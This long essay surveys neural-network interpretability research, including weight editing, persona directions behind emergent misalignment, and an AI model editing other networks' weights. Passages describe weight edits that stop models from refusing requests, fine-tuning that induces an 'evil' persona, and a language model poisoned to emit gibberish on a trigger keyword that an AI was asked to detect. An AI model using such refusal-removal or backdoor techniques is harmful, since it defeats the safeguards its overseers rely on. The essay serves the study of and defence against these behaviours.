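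The researchers used the method to reduce flattery and to induce misalignment. They report that its effects often carried over to new situations better than those of steering activations before the model's general abilities suffered. It also removed some of the flattery that task-specific fine-tuning had introduced, while preserving the improvement on the task. In preliminary tests, they could detect emergent misalignment by checking whether fine-tuning had moved the weights in an "evil" direction.

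The method makes a lasting change by arithmetic, but it doesn't require anyone to know what any individual weight does. The content of the edit comes entirely from training, whereas with ROME people at least chose the layer and the token. The method is therefore closer to fine-tuning than to a direct edit based on an explanation.

Researchers can also write an activation direction into the weights. If *u* is a direction of length 1 and *W* is a grid of weights that writes to the layer, replacing *W* with

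*W* − *u* (*u*ᵀ *W*)

prevents that grid from writing anything along *u*. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether edits that embed steering in the weights survive later training. One of their edits stopped five models from refusing requests. After ordinary fine-tuning it had lost 69 per cent of its effect on average, although later training with feedback from human preferences removed only 2 per cent.

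On average, later training reversed only 0.4 per cent of the change that the edits had made to the weights. The models seem to have learned to refuse without the direction that the researchers had removed. Checking that an edit is still in the weights is therefore not enough to show that it still works. Later training could likewise bring back an unwanted persona through directions other than the one removed.

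### Whether there is a single evil persona

All the steering methods assume that the trait has a direction, and the persona explanation adds that misaligned models share this direction. Several results from 2026 support a version of this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a small set of persona directions that researchers found in a model before anyone had made a misaligned copy, and compares their effect with that of random directions. Because the persona directions already existed, bad fine-tuning can't simply have created them.

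*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes that there is one general misalignment direction. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction calculated from this model lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent, but removing the direction calculated from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28 per cent. An editor who assumed that all misaligned copies share a direction could have removed the second one and more than tripled the rate of misaligned answers.

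The directions from the two copies were almost at right angles, with an average overlap of −0.04, but the directions from copies trained on medical and on financial advice had an overlap of 0.77. Earlier researchers had found similar directions in every model they compared, but Li and colleagues point out that the training data in those comparisons had a similar format. When they kept the content and changed the format, for example by writing bad medical advice as Python functions, misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

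They propose that a fine-tuned model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its training data. To test this, they used the activations of the original model, before the bad fine-tuning, to measure how far each of several hundred prompts was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil over twelve combinations of model and data. Models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern.

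The correlation is probably weaker for single prompts, because the researchers averaged scores over up to 20 prompts at a time and picked the layer where the pattern was clearest. Distance also did not predict what happened when they rephrased a question or added random tokens to it. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that activations from before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned a model's answers will be afterwards.

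Both explanations could be partly right. Fine-tuning could strengthen persona features, while similarity to the training data determines where they become active. But Li and colleagues' ablation rules out a single direction that researchers could find in one misaligned model and safely remove from any other.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on the same insecure code moved them towards the misaligned persona when only a small number of added weights were trained, but away from it when all the weights were trained. The proposed explanation is that when few weights can change, strengthening an existing persona is the easiest way to fit the examples, whereas when all of them can change, training can build a separate circuit for insecure code.

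It is also unclear to what extent "misalignment" is a single phenomenon. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores eight kinds of behaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed, and a model with a low overall rate could still show a large change in one behaviour. An edit that reduces the overall rate may therefore not affect the behaviour the editor cares about most.

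### A handle without a mechanism

Researchers can increase or reduce emergent misalignment using a direction in a model's activations. Experiments with random directions and separate models make it unlikely that this is a coincidence. Part of the cause is that bad examples strengthen features that existed before fine-tuning, at least under some training methods. Both the content and the format of the examples affect where the bad behaviour appears.

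Wang and colleagues don't know the mechanism the way Gao and colleagues knew how a sparse model closes a quotation. Nobody has traced which weights raise the toxic persona feature, or how the feature leads the model to answer a question about money with advice to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues call their understanding of how the features relate to behaviour limited, and suggest that explaining the relationship may require studying circuits. Their case was also unusually easy, because they already knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it at will and had a copy of the model from just before it appeared.

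This level of understanding meets only half of the intervention test. Researchers can usually predict that steering against a trait will reduce it, but Tang and colleagues' results were a surprise because nothing about the hallucination vector indicated that it would change refusals more than hallucination. How much this gap matters depends on the use. A developer who sees the toxic persona feature rise during training can stop and inspect the data, and a false alarm does little harm. Removing the feature before release is riskier, because the developer would need to know what else depends on it.

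## An AI system that repairs another network's weights

The language models that edited Ropinski and Kranz's bird classifiers mostly changed the final layer, without explaining the layers before it. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) made a more ambitious claim in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They reported that one of those models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can read the weights of other networks, repair them and write new ones without training. In the best-known experiment, Astra edited a small language model that kept getting stuck in its own reasoning, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

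If Astra found the fault by working out how the model computes, AI systems may be able to understand language models well enough to change their weights, which people have managed only for small networks. The repair is weak evidence of understanding if Astra tried edits until one worked.

### What Astra had to work with

The post describes eight experiments, and Astra had different tools in each. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) sorts them by whether Astra received the raw numbers, could write Python programs or could run the network. He objects that the post's summary begins with reading raw weights and goes straight to the repaired language model, although that repair relied on Python and test runs. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the same experiments by the strength of their evidence. The table combines both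 accounts.

| What Astra could use | Task | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | 4 of 4 right |
| Raw numbers | Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | 3 of 3 right |
| Raw numbers and one recorded failure | Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Success rose from 0 to 100% |
| Rules and code of a game | Write a network that plays it | 20,000 | Beat the longest-trained rival in 1 game of 3 |
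| Python | Name the language of small language models and find their copying heads | 7.2 million | Right for 3 of 3 models |
| Python | Pick the flattering one of two language models | 270 million | Failed in all 4 attempts |
| Python and attention patterns | The same | 270 million | 3 of 3 right |
| Python and up to 50 test runs | Write a network that plays Go | 1.5 million | Beat trained networks |
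| Python and up to 50 test runs | Repair Qwen3.5-0.8B | 800 million | 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Python and up to 50 test runs | Improve Gemma 3 270M | 270 million | 6.8% to at most 7.7% |

Astra made the car repair in a single reply, so trial and error can't explain it. The car had to back up before jumping a ramp, and the network had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw one recorded failure and changed 3.5 per cent of the weights, and the network then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. This result is good evidence that Astra can work out a useful edit from the numbers, though Maier points out that it is one task and one edit.

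The search for copying heads, which are attention heads that copy earlier text, involved three trained language models. In each model, Astra named exactly the heads that measurements had identified. It found them by multiplying weight matrices, a method that Elhage and colleagues had published. Astra can therefore apply a known interpretability method to a trained network without being told to.

In Go, Astra's network won 70 to 79 per cent of its games against a trained network of the same size when Astra could use 50 test runs, but only 26 to 43 per cent when it had none.

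### The looping fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a language model with about 800 million weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, it often repeated the same passages until it reached the testers' limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. In all, 93 per cent of its answers reached that limit. The model's documentation warns of such loops under the settings the testers used.

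Astra could analyse the weights in Python and had 50 test runs, each of which could cover a batch of practice problems. According to *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (Goedecke, 2026), Astra wrote four pairs of texts, measured which weights contributed to looping, reduced those weights and tested the result. A Russian news report, *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), places the fault in layers 15 and 19, where blocks of ordinary neurons wrote a direction associated with looping. Astra subtracted this direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the business magazine Инк.

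Like the edits that Glass and colleagues built into the weights, this one reduces what the neurons write along one direction and leaves the rest of their output alone. Its effects went beyond mathematics:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, a test of following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
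| MATH-500 answers that reached the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

Before the edit, the model finished about 7 per cent of its answers and got about 8 per cent right, so nearly every answer it finished must have been correct. After the edit, it finished 66.9 per cent and got 48.1 per cent right, or about 72 per cent of those it finished. The model could evidently already solve many of these problems, and the edit let it finish its answers. The MIT researchers say the edit added no mathematical ability.

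The attempt on Gemma 3 270M supports this. That model rarely loops, and Astra raised its score from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. The model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra had no single cause that a local edit could remove.

The result for Qwen is well documented. The MIT researchers published their logs, and an engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used them to rebuild the edited model and ran the evaluation again. The method's reliability is less clear, because Astra had only one session for each budget of test runs, and more runs didn't always help. In the session with 25 runs, the edited model scored only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500. It scored 39.9 per cent on IFEval, below the 49.0 per cent from the session with 10 runs.

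The researchers also did not compare the edit with easier remedies, such as changing how the model picks its next word. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Curtis Pyke that the edit's gain shrinks sharply under other settings for picking the next word.

### Fifty requests, one by one

Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher would have repaired Qwen in the same way, with ordinary steering techniques. That makes the repair less mysterious, but human researchers also search by trial and error. Finding out how much Astra relied on trial and error requires a record of everything it tried.

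In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave Astra the same kind of task on two sizes of Qwen3.5 and seven benchmarks. Astra could again make 50 requests to run the model, each producing up to 512 answers. They told Astra to base its edits on an understanding of the network and not to use training.

In the main mathematics search, Astra first looked at 128 answers, of which 111 had reached the length limit. It then tried edits on 48 practice problems, with a shorter limit of 8,192 tokens:

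| Edit | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Halve the output of an attention head in layer 15 | 9 |
| Switch that head off | 8 |
| Switch off a head in layer 23 | 5 |
| Remove a "repetition" direction from four layers | 8 |
| Switch off 24 neurons that respond to repetition | 10 |
| Switch off 10 neurons that promote reconsidering | 9 |
| Redirect the output of neuron 40 in layer 23 | 1 |
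| Subtract half of a "doubt" direction from the output of neuron 507 in layer 23 | 18 |
| Subtract all of it | 20 |

Seven edits did little or made things worse before the eighth worked. The doubt direction itself came from an idea about the fault, which was that the model loops because it keeps questioning its own work. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activations with a list of numbers for that word. Astra averaged the lists for "Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", and subtracted the average for words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "So". After a small adjustment, it scaled the result to length 1 and called it *u*. The edit was

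new output weights of neuron 507 = old output weights − *u*.

If the neuron's activation is *a*, the layer's output changes by −*a* *u*. Suppose *a* is 2, and the lists for "Wait" and "Therefore" have dot products with *u* of 0.4 and −0.3. If we ignore later rescaling, the score of "Wait" falls by 0.8 and the score of "Therefore" rises by 0.6. This multiplies the probability of "Therefore" relative to "Wait" by *e*^1.4, or about four.

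Astra also ran controls on the same 48 problems. Adding half the direction instead of subtracting it left no correct answers, which is consistent with the idea about doubt. Subtracting a random direction of the same length gave 10 correct answers, half as many as subtracting the doubt direction. The idea about doubt therefore helped, although a single random direction is a weak comparison. On 1,152 fresh practice problems, correct answers rose from 126 to 484. On MATH-500, which Astra never saw, accuracy rose from 8.35 to 37.80 per cent.

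The controls suggest that neuron 507 was not the faulty part. When Astra switched the neuron off, the model got 4 answers right, compared with 6 originally. If the neuron had caused the loops, switching it off should have helped. More likely, the neuron happened to be active at useful times, and the edit used it to give the model a new way of suppressing doubt. The log includes no test of the same direction on randomly chosen neurons, so it is unclear how many others would have worked as well.

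Two further searches for the same model and test found different edits. All three changed the output weights of the neurons in layer 23:

| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Main search | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| First repeat | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

The MIT edit worked in layers 15 and 19 instead, so at least three quite different changes largely fix the same fault. As with ROME, a working edit doesn't show that the editor has found the source of the fault.

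Some other edits in the study look even more as if they were found by search. To make the larger model follow instructions better, Astra multiplied one neuron's output weights by −32, which raised the score by 1.85 points. No account of that neuron explains why the factor should be −32 rather than −3. Astra also multiplied the output of one attention head in the same model by 2.5 for a coding test, and switched that head off for a science test.

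Searching can also turn up edits that help on practice problems but not on the real test. One edit to the larger model raised its mathematics score by 29.69 points on a batch of practice problems but lowered it by 0.35 points on the real test. Astra had already rejected that edit. In six of the 16 searches, it kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm an improvement.

Astra found the Qwen repair by searching, and a partly correct explanation made that search much shorter. Astra could try only a few dozen edits in a model with 800 million weights, so it needed good ideas about where to look. It used test runs to determine which neuron to use and how strongly to change it, because the explanation covered neither.

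### Taking the search away

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) is meant to measure what a language model can still do when it can't search freely. The benchmark has 42 tasks and limits how often the model may run the network it is working on. Many tasks allow no runs at all. Software tracks the arithmetic in the model's Python programs and raises an alarm if a program multiplies activations by one layer's weights after another, which would amount to running the network in secret.

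An edit's score starts as the share of the possible improvement it achieves, and is reduced if the edit harms other abilities. For example, an edit that achieves 0.6 of the possible improvement but lowers other abilities by 10 per cent scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, before small deductions for large edits and for test runs.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.74 | 0.93 |
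| Writing networks | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Repairing networks | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 of 13 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Both models did well at reading small networks and writing new ones, but much worse at repairs. On four tasks about reasoning loops like Qwen's, Opus 5.5 scored above zero in three and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 in one. The other models that attempted these tasks scored zero. Marasini and colleagues didn't test Astra. For about half of the 42 tasks, their own reference solution used information that the tested models didn't get, so low scores may partly reflect tasks that nobody could do under the rules.

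The row on impossible edits is relevant to Gemma because someone who understood that model would know before trying that it had no local fault to remove. In these tasks, a model has to tell whether an ability is blocked or missing, and the Claude models did about as well as guessing.

### What the first layer gives away

Reading the weights looks like the strongest of these abilities, and the result replicated when Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London spent three days repeating the MIT experiments. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game correctly in all 12 attempts and dropped to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so their answers came from the weights.

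Most of the information, however, is in the first layer. The networks receive a ten-by-ten grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt names these channels. Training changes the weights from a grid cell only if something appears in that cell, so the weights from unused cells keep their small starting values. The large weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object has been. Goedecke computed this map with three lines of Python. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the paddle appears on this map as a row along the bottom.

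To see whether Astra could read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the MIT experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up from nine holes and the player has to walk to one and hit it. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three attempts. It had less success with the rules, describing the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another new game, a falling asteroid has to dodge a spaceship's bullets. Astra described the movement almost exactly but missed that the ship fires the bullets, and called the game Frogger every time.

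Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar split when he gave Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, but no tools. Opus's calculations were often good. For example, one network had stopped training after three updates. Its stored running averages started at 1 and kept 90 per cent of their old value at each update, so 0.9³ = 0.729 of the starting value was left. Opus noticed values near 0.729 and inferred about three updates.

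Opus's account of what the networks recognise depended on the examples being familiar. CIFAR-10 is a well-known collection of images in ten classes, and networks trained on it usually have vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest. Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a trained network so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which doesn't affect how well the network works. Opus found from the weights that these four outputs belong together, but named them as if the classes were in their usual order. It labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

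A second network classified satellite photographs of land with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus identified a feature for dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, the output for trees, but named that output "frog". Most of Ahmed's experiments are single runs with one model, and he didn't test Astra, but they show how an explanation can contain correct measurements and still reach a false conclusion.

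The same problem arose when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to find a sabotaged language model. They trained two small models and poisoned one so that it would write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weights as text but couldn't run any code. When the poison was present throughout training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 attempts. When the researchers added the poison in a short final stage, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Random guessing would get at least 7 right about one time in six.

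Astra never found the keyword. In the first case, it noticed that a few rarely used tokens had trained embeddings in one model and untrained ones in the other, and wrongly concluded that these tokens were the trigger. The researchers think these tokens were trained because the gibberish drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra also picked the malicious one of two small add-ons to a language model in 23 of 32 attempts, better than chance, but couldn't describe what the add-on did. A developer could use such a warning to decide which model to inspect, but not which weights to change.

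### Networks that began as programs

One of the networks in these experiments did have a complete explanation, and Astra had written it. Astra produced the Breakout network's 20,486 weights in a single reply without tools. The network scored 517 points, against 25 for one that the MIT researchers had trained, although better-tuned training reaches far higher scores on this game. In the replication, three new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote successful networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that Goworek and colleagues had invented, so it wasn't copying a network it had seen.

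The researchers then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 separately to turn one of these networks back into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights but not run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

According to both programs, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. A simplified version of that last step, with *l* for the landing column and *p* for the paddle's column, needs only two neurons:

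move right = ReLU(1,000 (*l* − *p*))
move left = ReLU(1,000 (*p* − *l*))

If the ball will land in column 6 and the paddle is in column 4, the first neuron outputs 2,000 and the second outputs 0, so the paddle moves right. Someone who wanted the paddle to avoid the ball could swap the two outputs and know what would happen.

The real network is easy to read for the same reasons. Only 815 of its weights are not zero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Its second layer has weights of up to 1,000, so the neurons there act as switches that are either on or off. Astra decided what each neuron should do before it set the weights, so a reader can work out every neuron's purpose. Trained networks are not planned this way. The researchers' comparison network uses nearly all of its weights, with a typical size of 0.08, and spreads its computation across many neurons.

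People had built networks this way before. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language that describes the steps a transformer can carry out. They built Tracr to give researchers networks whose mechanisms they already know, so that they could check whether interpretability methods find those mechanisms. Language models do the translation less formally, and they also have to invent the program. They learned to do this in stages. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored only about 31.

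*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) confirmed the pattern on 20 unpublished games. When language models could design their own networks, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. Ordinary Python programs written by the same models played better than the networks. The networks they wrote in a fixed design were also fragile. Random changes no larger than one step of further training removed most of their success.

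Networks are harder to write by hand for tasks that have no simple program. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its three attempts averaged 49.6 per cent accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82.0 per cent, and a trained network of the same design reaches 96.7 per cent. Astra described digits as strokes, loops and bars, which worked fairly well for 0 and 1 but badly for 9.

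Language models can sometimes write a network from general knowledge instead of a precise rule. In *Weight-Space Programming for Materials Science*, Alvi and Arróyave (2026) asked language models to write 16-neuron networks that predict alloy properties, without showing them any measurements. The best model's networks ranked real alloys with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.62 for the best simple formula. The language models were less successful at reading and editing trained networks.

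The perfect match in Breakout therefore shows only that language models can recover a program from weights that were compiled from one. Most networks that people want to change were produced by training.

### When only the AI system has the explanation

Suppose Astra repairs a model and gives its developers a page of explanation. By Sharkey and colleagues' definition, the developers understand the model if they can use the explanation to predict or control its behaviour. They don't need to have discovered the mechanism themselves, just as someone can learn how an engine works from a textbook. But developers who have to ask Astra about each new edit are relying on an expert, and they need a reason other than their own understanding to trust its answers.

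The Breakout program is the clearest case of a person gaining understanding from an AI system. It is an ordinary program, and reading it shows that the network ignores the bricks, which isn't obvious from watching the game. Anyone can test this by moving the bricks and checking whether the paddle moves as before. A person learns less from the explanation of the Qwen repair. They can follow the idea that the edit discourages doubt, but that idea doesn't explain why the model began to loop through doubts, or why neuron 507 was a good place to intervene.

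An AI system can produce fluent explanations far faster than people can check them, and its confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Opus 5.5 was 70 per cent confident that the satellite network classified animals. Explanations can also agree and still be wrong, because systems with similar training may share mistaken assumptions. Two sessions of Opus 5.5 read two networks for Japanese characters, and both concluded with at least 80 per cent confidence that the images came from MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits.

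A developer can test the explanation by turning it into a prediction before running the network. Astra's claim about the poisoned model implies that the rare tokens should make that model write gibberish, so the developer could put them in a prompt. If the model answered normally, the explanation would be wrong, even though Astra had picked the right model.

Developers can also remove clues that help an AI system guess well. Ahmed renumbered the outputs, which makes remembered labels useless without changing the mechanism. Marasini and colleagues similarly reorder and rotate the internal parts of their test networks, so that a model can't rely on having read where a known fault is. Ahmed also suggests giving the AI system one concrete input and asking for the network's exact output. A system that had followed the whole computation should come close.

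Compiled networks can be used to test an AI system, because their makers know what mechanism they built. If the system fails to recover that mechanism, we have no reason to trust it on harder cases. Passing the test is weaker evidence, since Goworek and colleagues caution that nobody has yet established how relevant compiled networks are to trained ones.

Each of these checks needs code and someone to judge the results, and researchers increasingly give that work to AI systems. Astra and Opus 5.5 wrote most of the code for the Turing Institute's replication, which nobody has independently reviewed, and Ahmed scored Opus's answers with the help of another Claude session. A person who wants to rely on an AI system's explanation should keep at least one check simple enough to do without an AI system. For the Breakout network, that means running the program and the network on the same game states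 and counting the moves that differ.

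## Which tests show that an explanation is good enough

Running the Breakout program alongside the network shows whether the two make the same moves, but not whether someone could use the program to predict the effect of changing the network's weights. Researchers checked the seven cases in different ways, so the table compares them on the four tests from the first section.

| Case | Prediction | Intervention | Reconstruction | Proof |
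|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Mostly: orientation, but not fine detail | Side effects untested | Yes for shape, no for colour and texture | No |
| Small arithmetic transformers | Yes | Yes, for the ablations tried | Partly: a formula can replace the output scores | Yes |
| ARC's tiny recurrent networks | Yes with 10 weights, partly with 432 | Little tested | Hand-written networks do the task, but differently | Estimates, not guarantees |
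| Facts edited with ROME | Rewordings yes, consequences no | Only within the edited layer | No: a search supplies the new value | No |
| Circuits in sparse transformers | Yes for the bracket circuit | Ablations yes, side effects mostly unknown | Not tried | No |
| Persona directions | Partly: an early warning of misalignment | Intended effect yes, side effects no | No | No |
| Astra's repair of Qwen | Weakly | Direction yes, choice of neuron no | No | No |

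No case passes all four tests. The arithmetic transformers come closest, but they are tiny compared with ordinary language models. When a case has not passed a test, either it failed or nobody has tried. A pass also means more on some tests than on others, because false explanations can pass some tests more easily.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

The intervention test resembles the philosopher James Woodward's argument in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining something means knowing what would change if someone intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle down doesn't cause a storm. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model misbehaves may not cause the misbehaviour.

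Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), puts more weight on what a person can do. He holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory of it, and that a sign of this is seeing roughly what follows from the theory without an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that attention scores rise with the size of a number can see at once that reversing a sign will make the network favour small numbers. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, similarly say that grasping a fact about a system means being able to use it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete a task.

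An explanation can meet Woodward's standard without meeting de Regt's. ARC expects that some explanations could be as large as the network and readable only by an algorithm. The algorithm could use such an explanation to answer every question about interventions, as Woodward requires, but no person would understand the network in de Regt's sense.

A usable explanation also has to be short, and some researchers doubt that short ones exist. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network stores what it has learned in millions of weights. They conclude that the code and the training process are far easier to understand than the trained network.

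Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite conjecture, that people can understand the algorithms of networks that generalise. A network can only answer new questions correctly by using regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that being short isn't enough to make a description understandable, since a compressed file is no easier to understand than the original.

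The seven cases give some support to both sides. A short program generated 50,000 weights for detecting curves, but nobody has a short explanation of why the noise in the largest-number networks cancels. A language model may also have learned many separate regularities. Each could have a short description even if the full list were too long for anyone to read.

### A radio and a microprocessor

Standard experiments can fail to show how a device works, even one that engineers already understand. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made this point in *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), a satirical essay about his own field. He imagines biologists studying a large supply of identical radios by removing one part at a time. They find parts whose removal silences the radio and argue about which is the most important, until someone discovers a switch between AM and FM that determines which parts matter.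 They could repair a radio by replacing a burnt-out part, but a list of important parts wouldn't help them repair one that fails because several intact parts are slightly out of tune.

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried out a real version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers, while it ran three video games, and applied common methods of neuroscience to its 3,510 transistors. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some that were necessary for only one game. These transistors carry out small general steps, such as parts of an addition, that not every game needs, but a researcher could have wrongly concluded that the chip contains a transistor for Donkey Kong, one of the three games.

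The false theory that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong would pass a narrow intervention test. It correctly predicts that disabling the transistor stops Donkey Kong and leaves the two other games running. Testing many more games would probably show that the theory is false, since some of them would also need the step that the transistor carries out. Interpretability researchers often study a single task, such as choosing between two names, and can make the same mistake.

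More precise measurements wouldn't have prevented this, because Jonas and Kording could record every transistor exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that interpretability researchers are in the same position. They can read and change any number in a network exactly and still not know how the network works.

### Thousands of explanations that predict equally well

An explanation that passes the prediction test captures something that holds beyond the examples it was based on. Kästner and Crook cite CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had given no reason to expect this. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the error easy to explain and predict.

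However, a false explanation can predict a network's outputs, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations remain when the usual criteria are applied strictly. The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search completely.

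The researchers first tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the activations at every step. They found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is *A* + *B*, which is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes OR if we count any activation above 0.5 as true, and AND if we count only activations above 1.5. The other neurons rule out some of these interpretations, but usually not all of them.

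Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the algorithms' steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

To see why this matters to an editor, consider an invented network that adds up two halves and answers 1 if the sum is above 0.5:

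left half = ReLU(*A* − *B*) + ReLU(*B* − *A*)
right half = ReLU(*A* + *B*) − 2 ReLU(*A* + *B* − 1)

Each half equals 1 for the inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11, so each is a perfect circuit by itself. Someone who finds the left half will say the network checks for "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*", while someone who finds the right half will say it checks for "at least one, but not both".

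Suppose the first person wants the network to output 1 only for "*A* without *B*" and deletes ReLU(*B* − *A*). For the input 01, the left half now gives 0, but the right half still gives 1, so the network still outputs 1. The explanation correctly predicted every output of the original network but not the effect of the edit. Ablating the whole left half first would have revealed the problem, because the network would have kept working without it.

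The number of explanations rose with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

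An XOR network has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong. Results from larger models are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, changing the input texts led to circuits that had different parts but were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

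In the same work, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with those from another input. Whether an explanation passes can therefore depend on which method the researcher uses.

### A map that does the work itself

Many researchers prefer a stricter check that compares a network with a proposed algorithm step by step. For example, a good language model continues the text "Ann and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave the milk to" with "Ann". A proposed algorithm might use one variable that records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. To test this, researchers run the model on another text where the giver is mentioned first, copy the activations that are supposed to hold the variable, and insert them into the run on the original text. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer "Ben". The share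 of such swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange accuracy.

The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first need a map that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be anything, as the formal theory allows. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

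- the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations leads to every possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network performs the task correctly.

A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table. Since no two inputs share the same activations, the map can identify the input from its activations, calculate the algorithm's variables itself, and produce activations that make the network give the desired answer. Interchange accuracy can therefore be perfect even if the network doesn't compute those variables.

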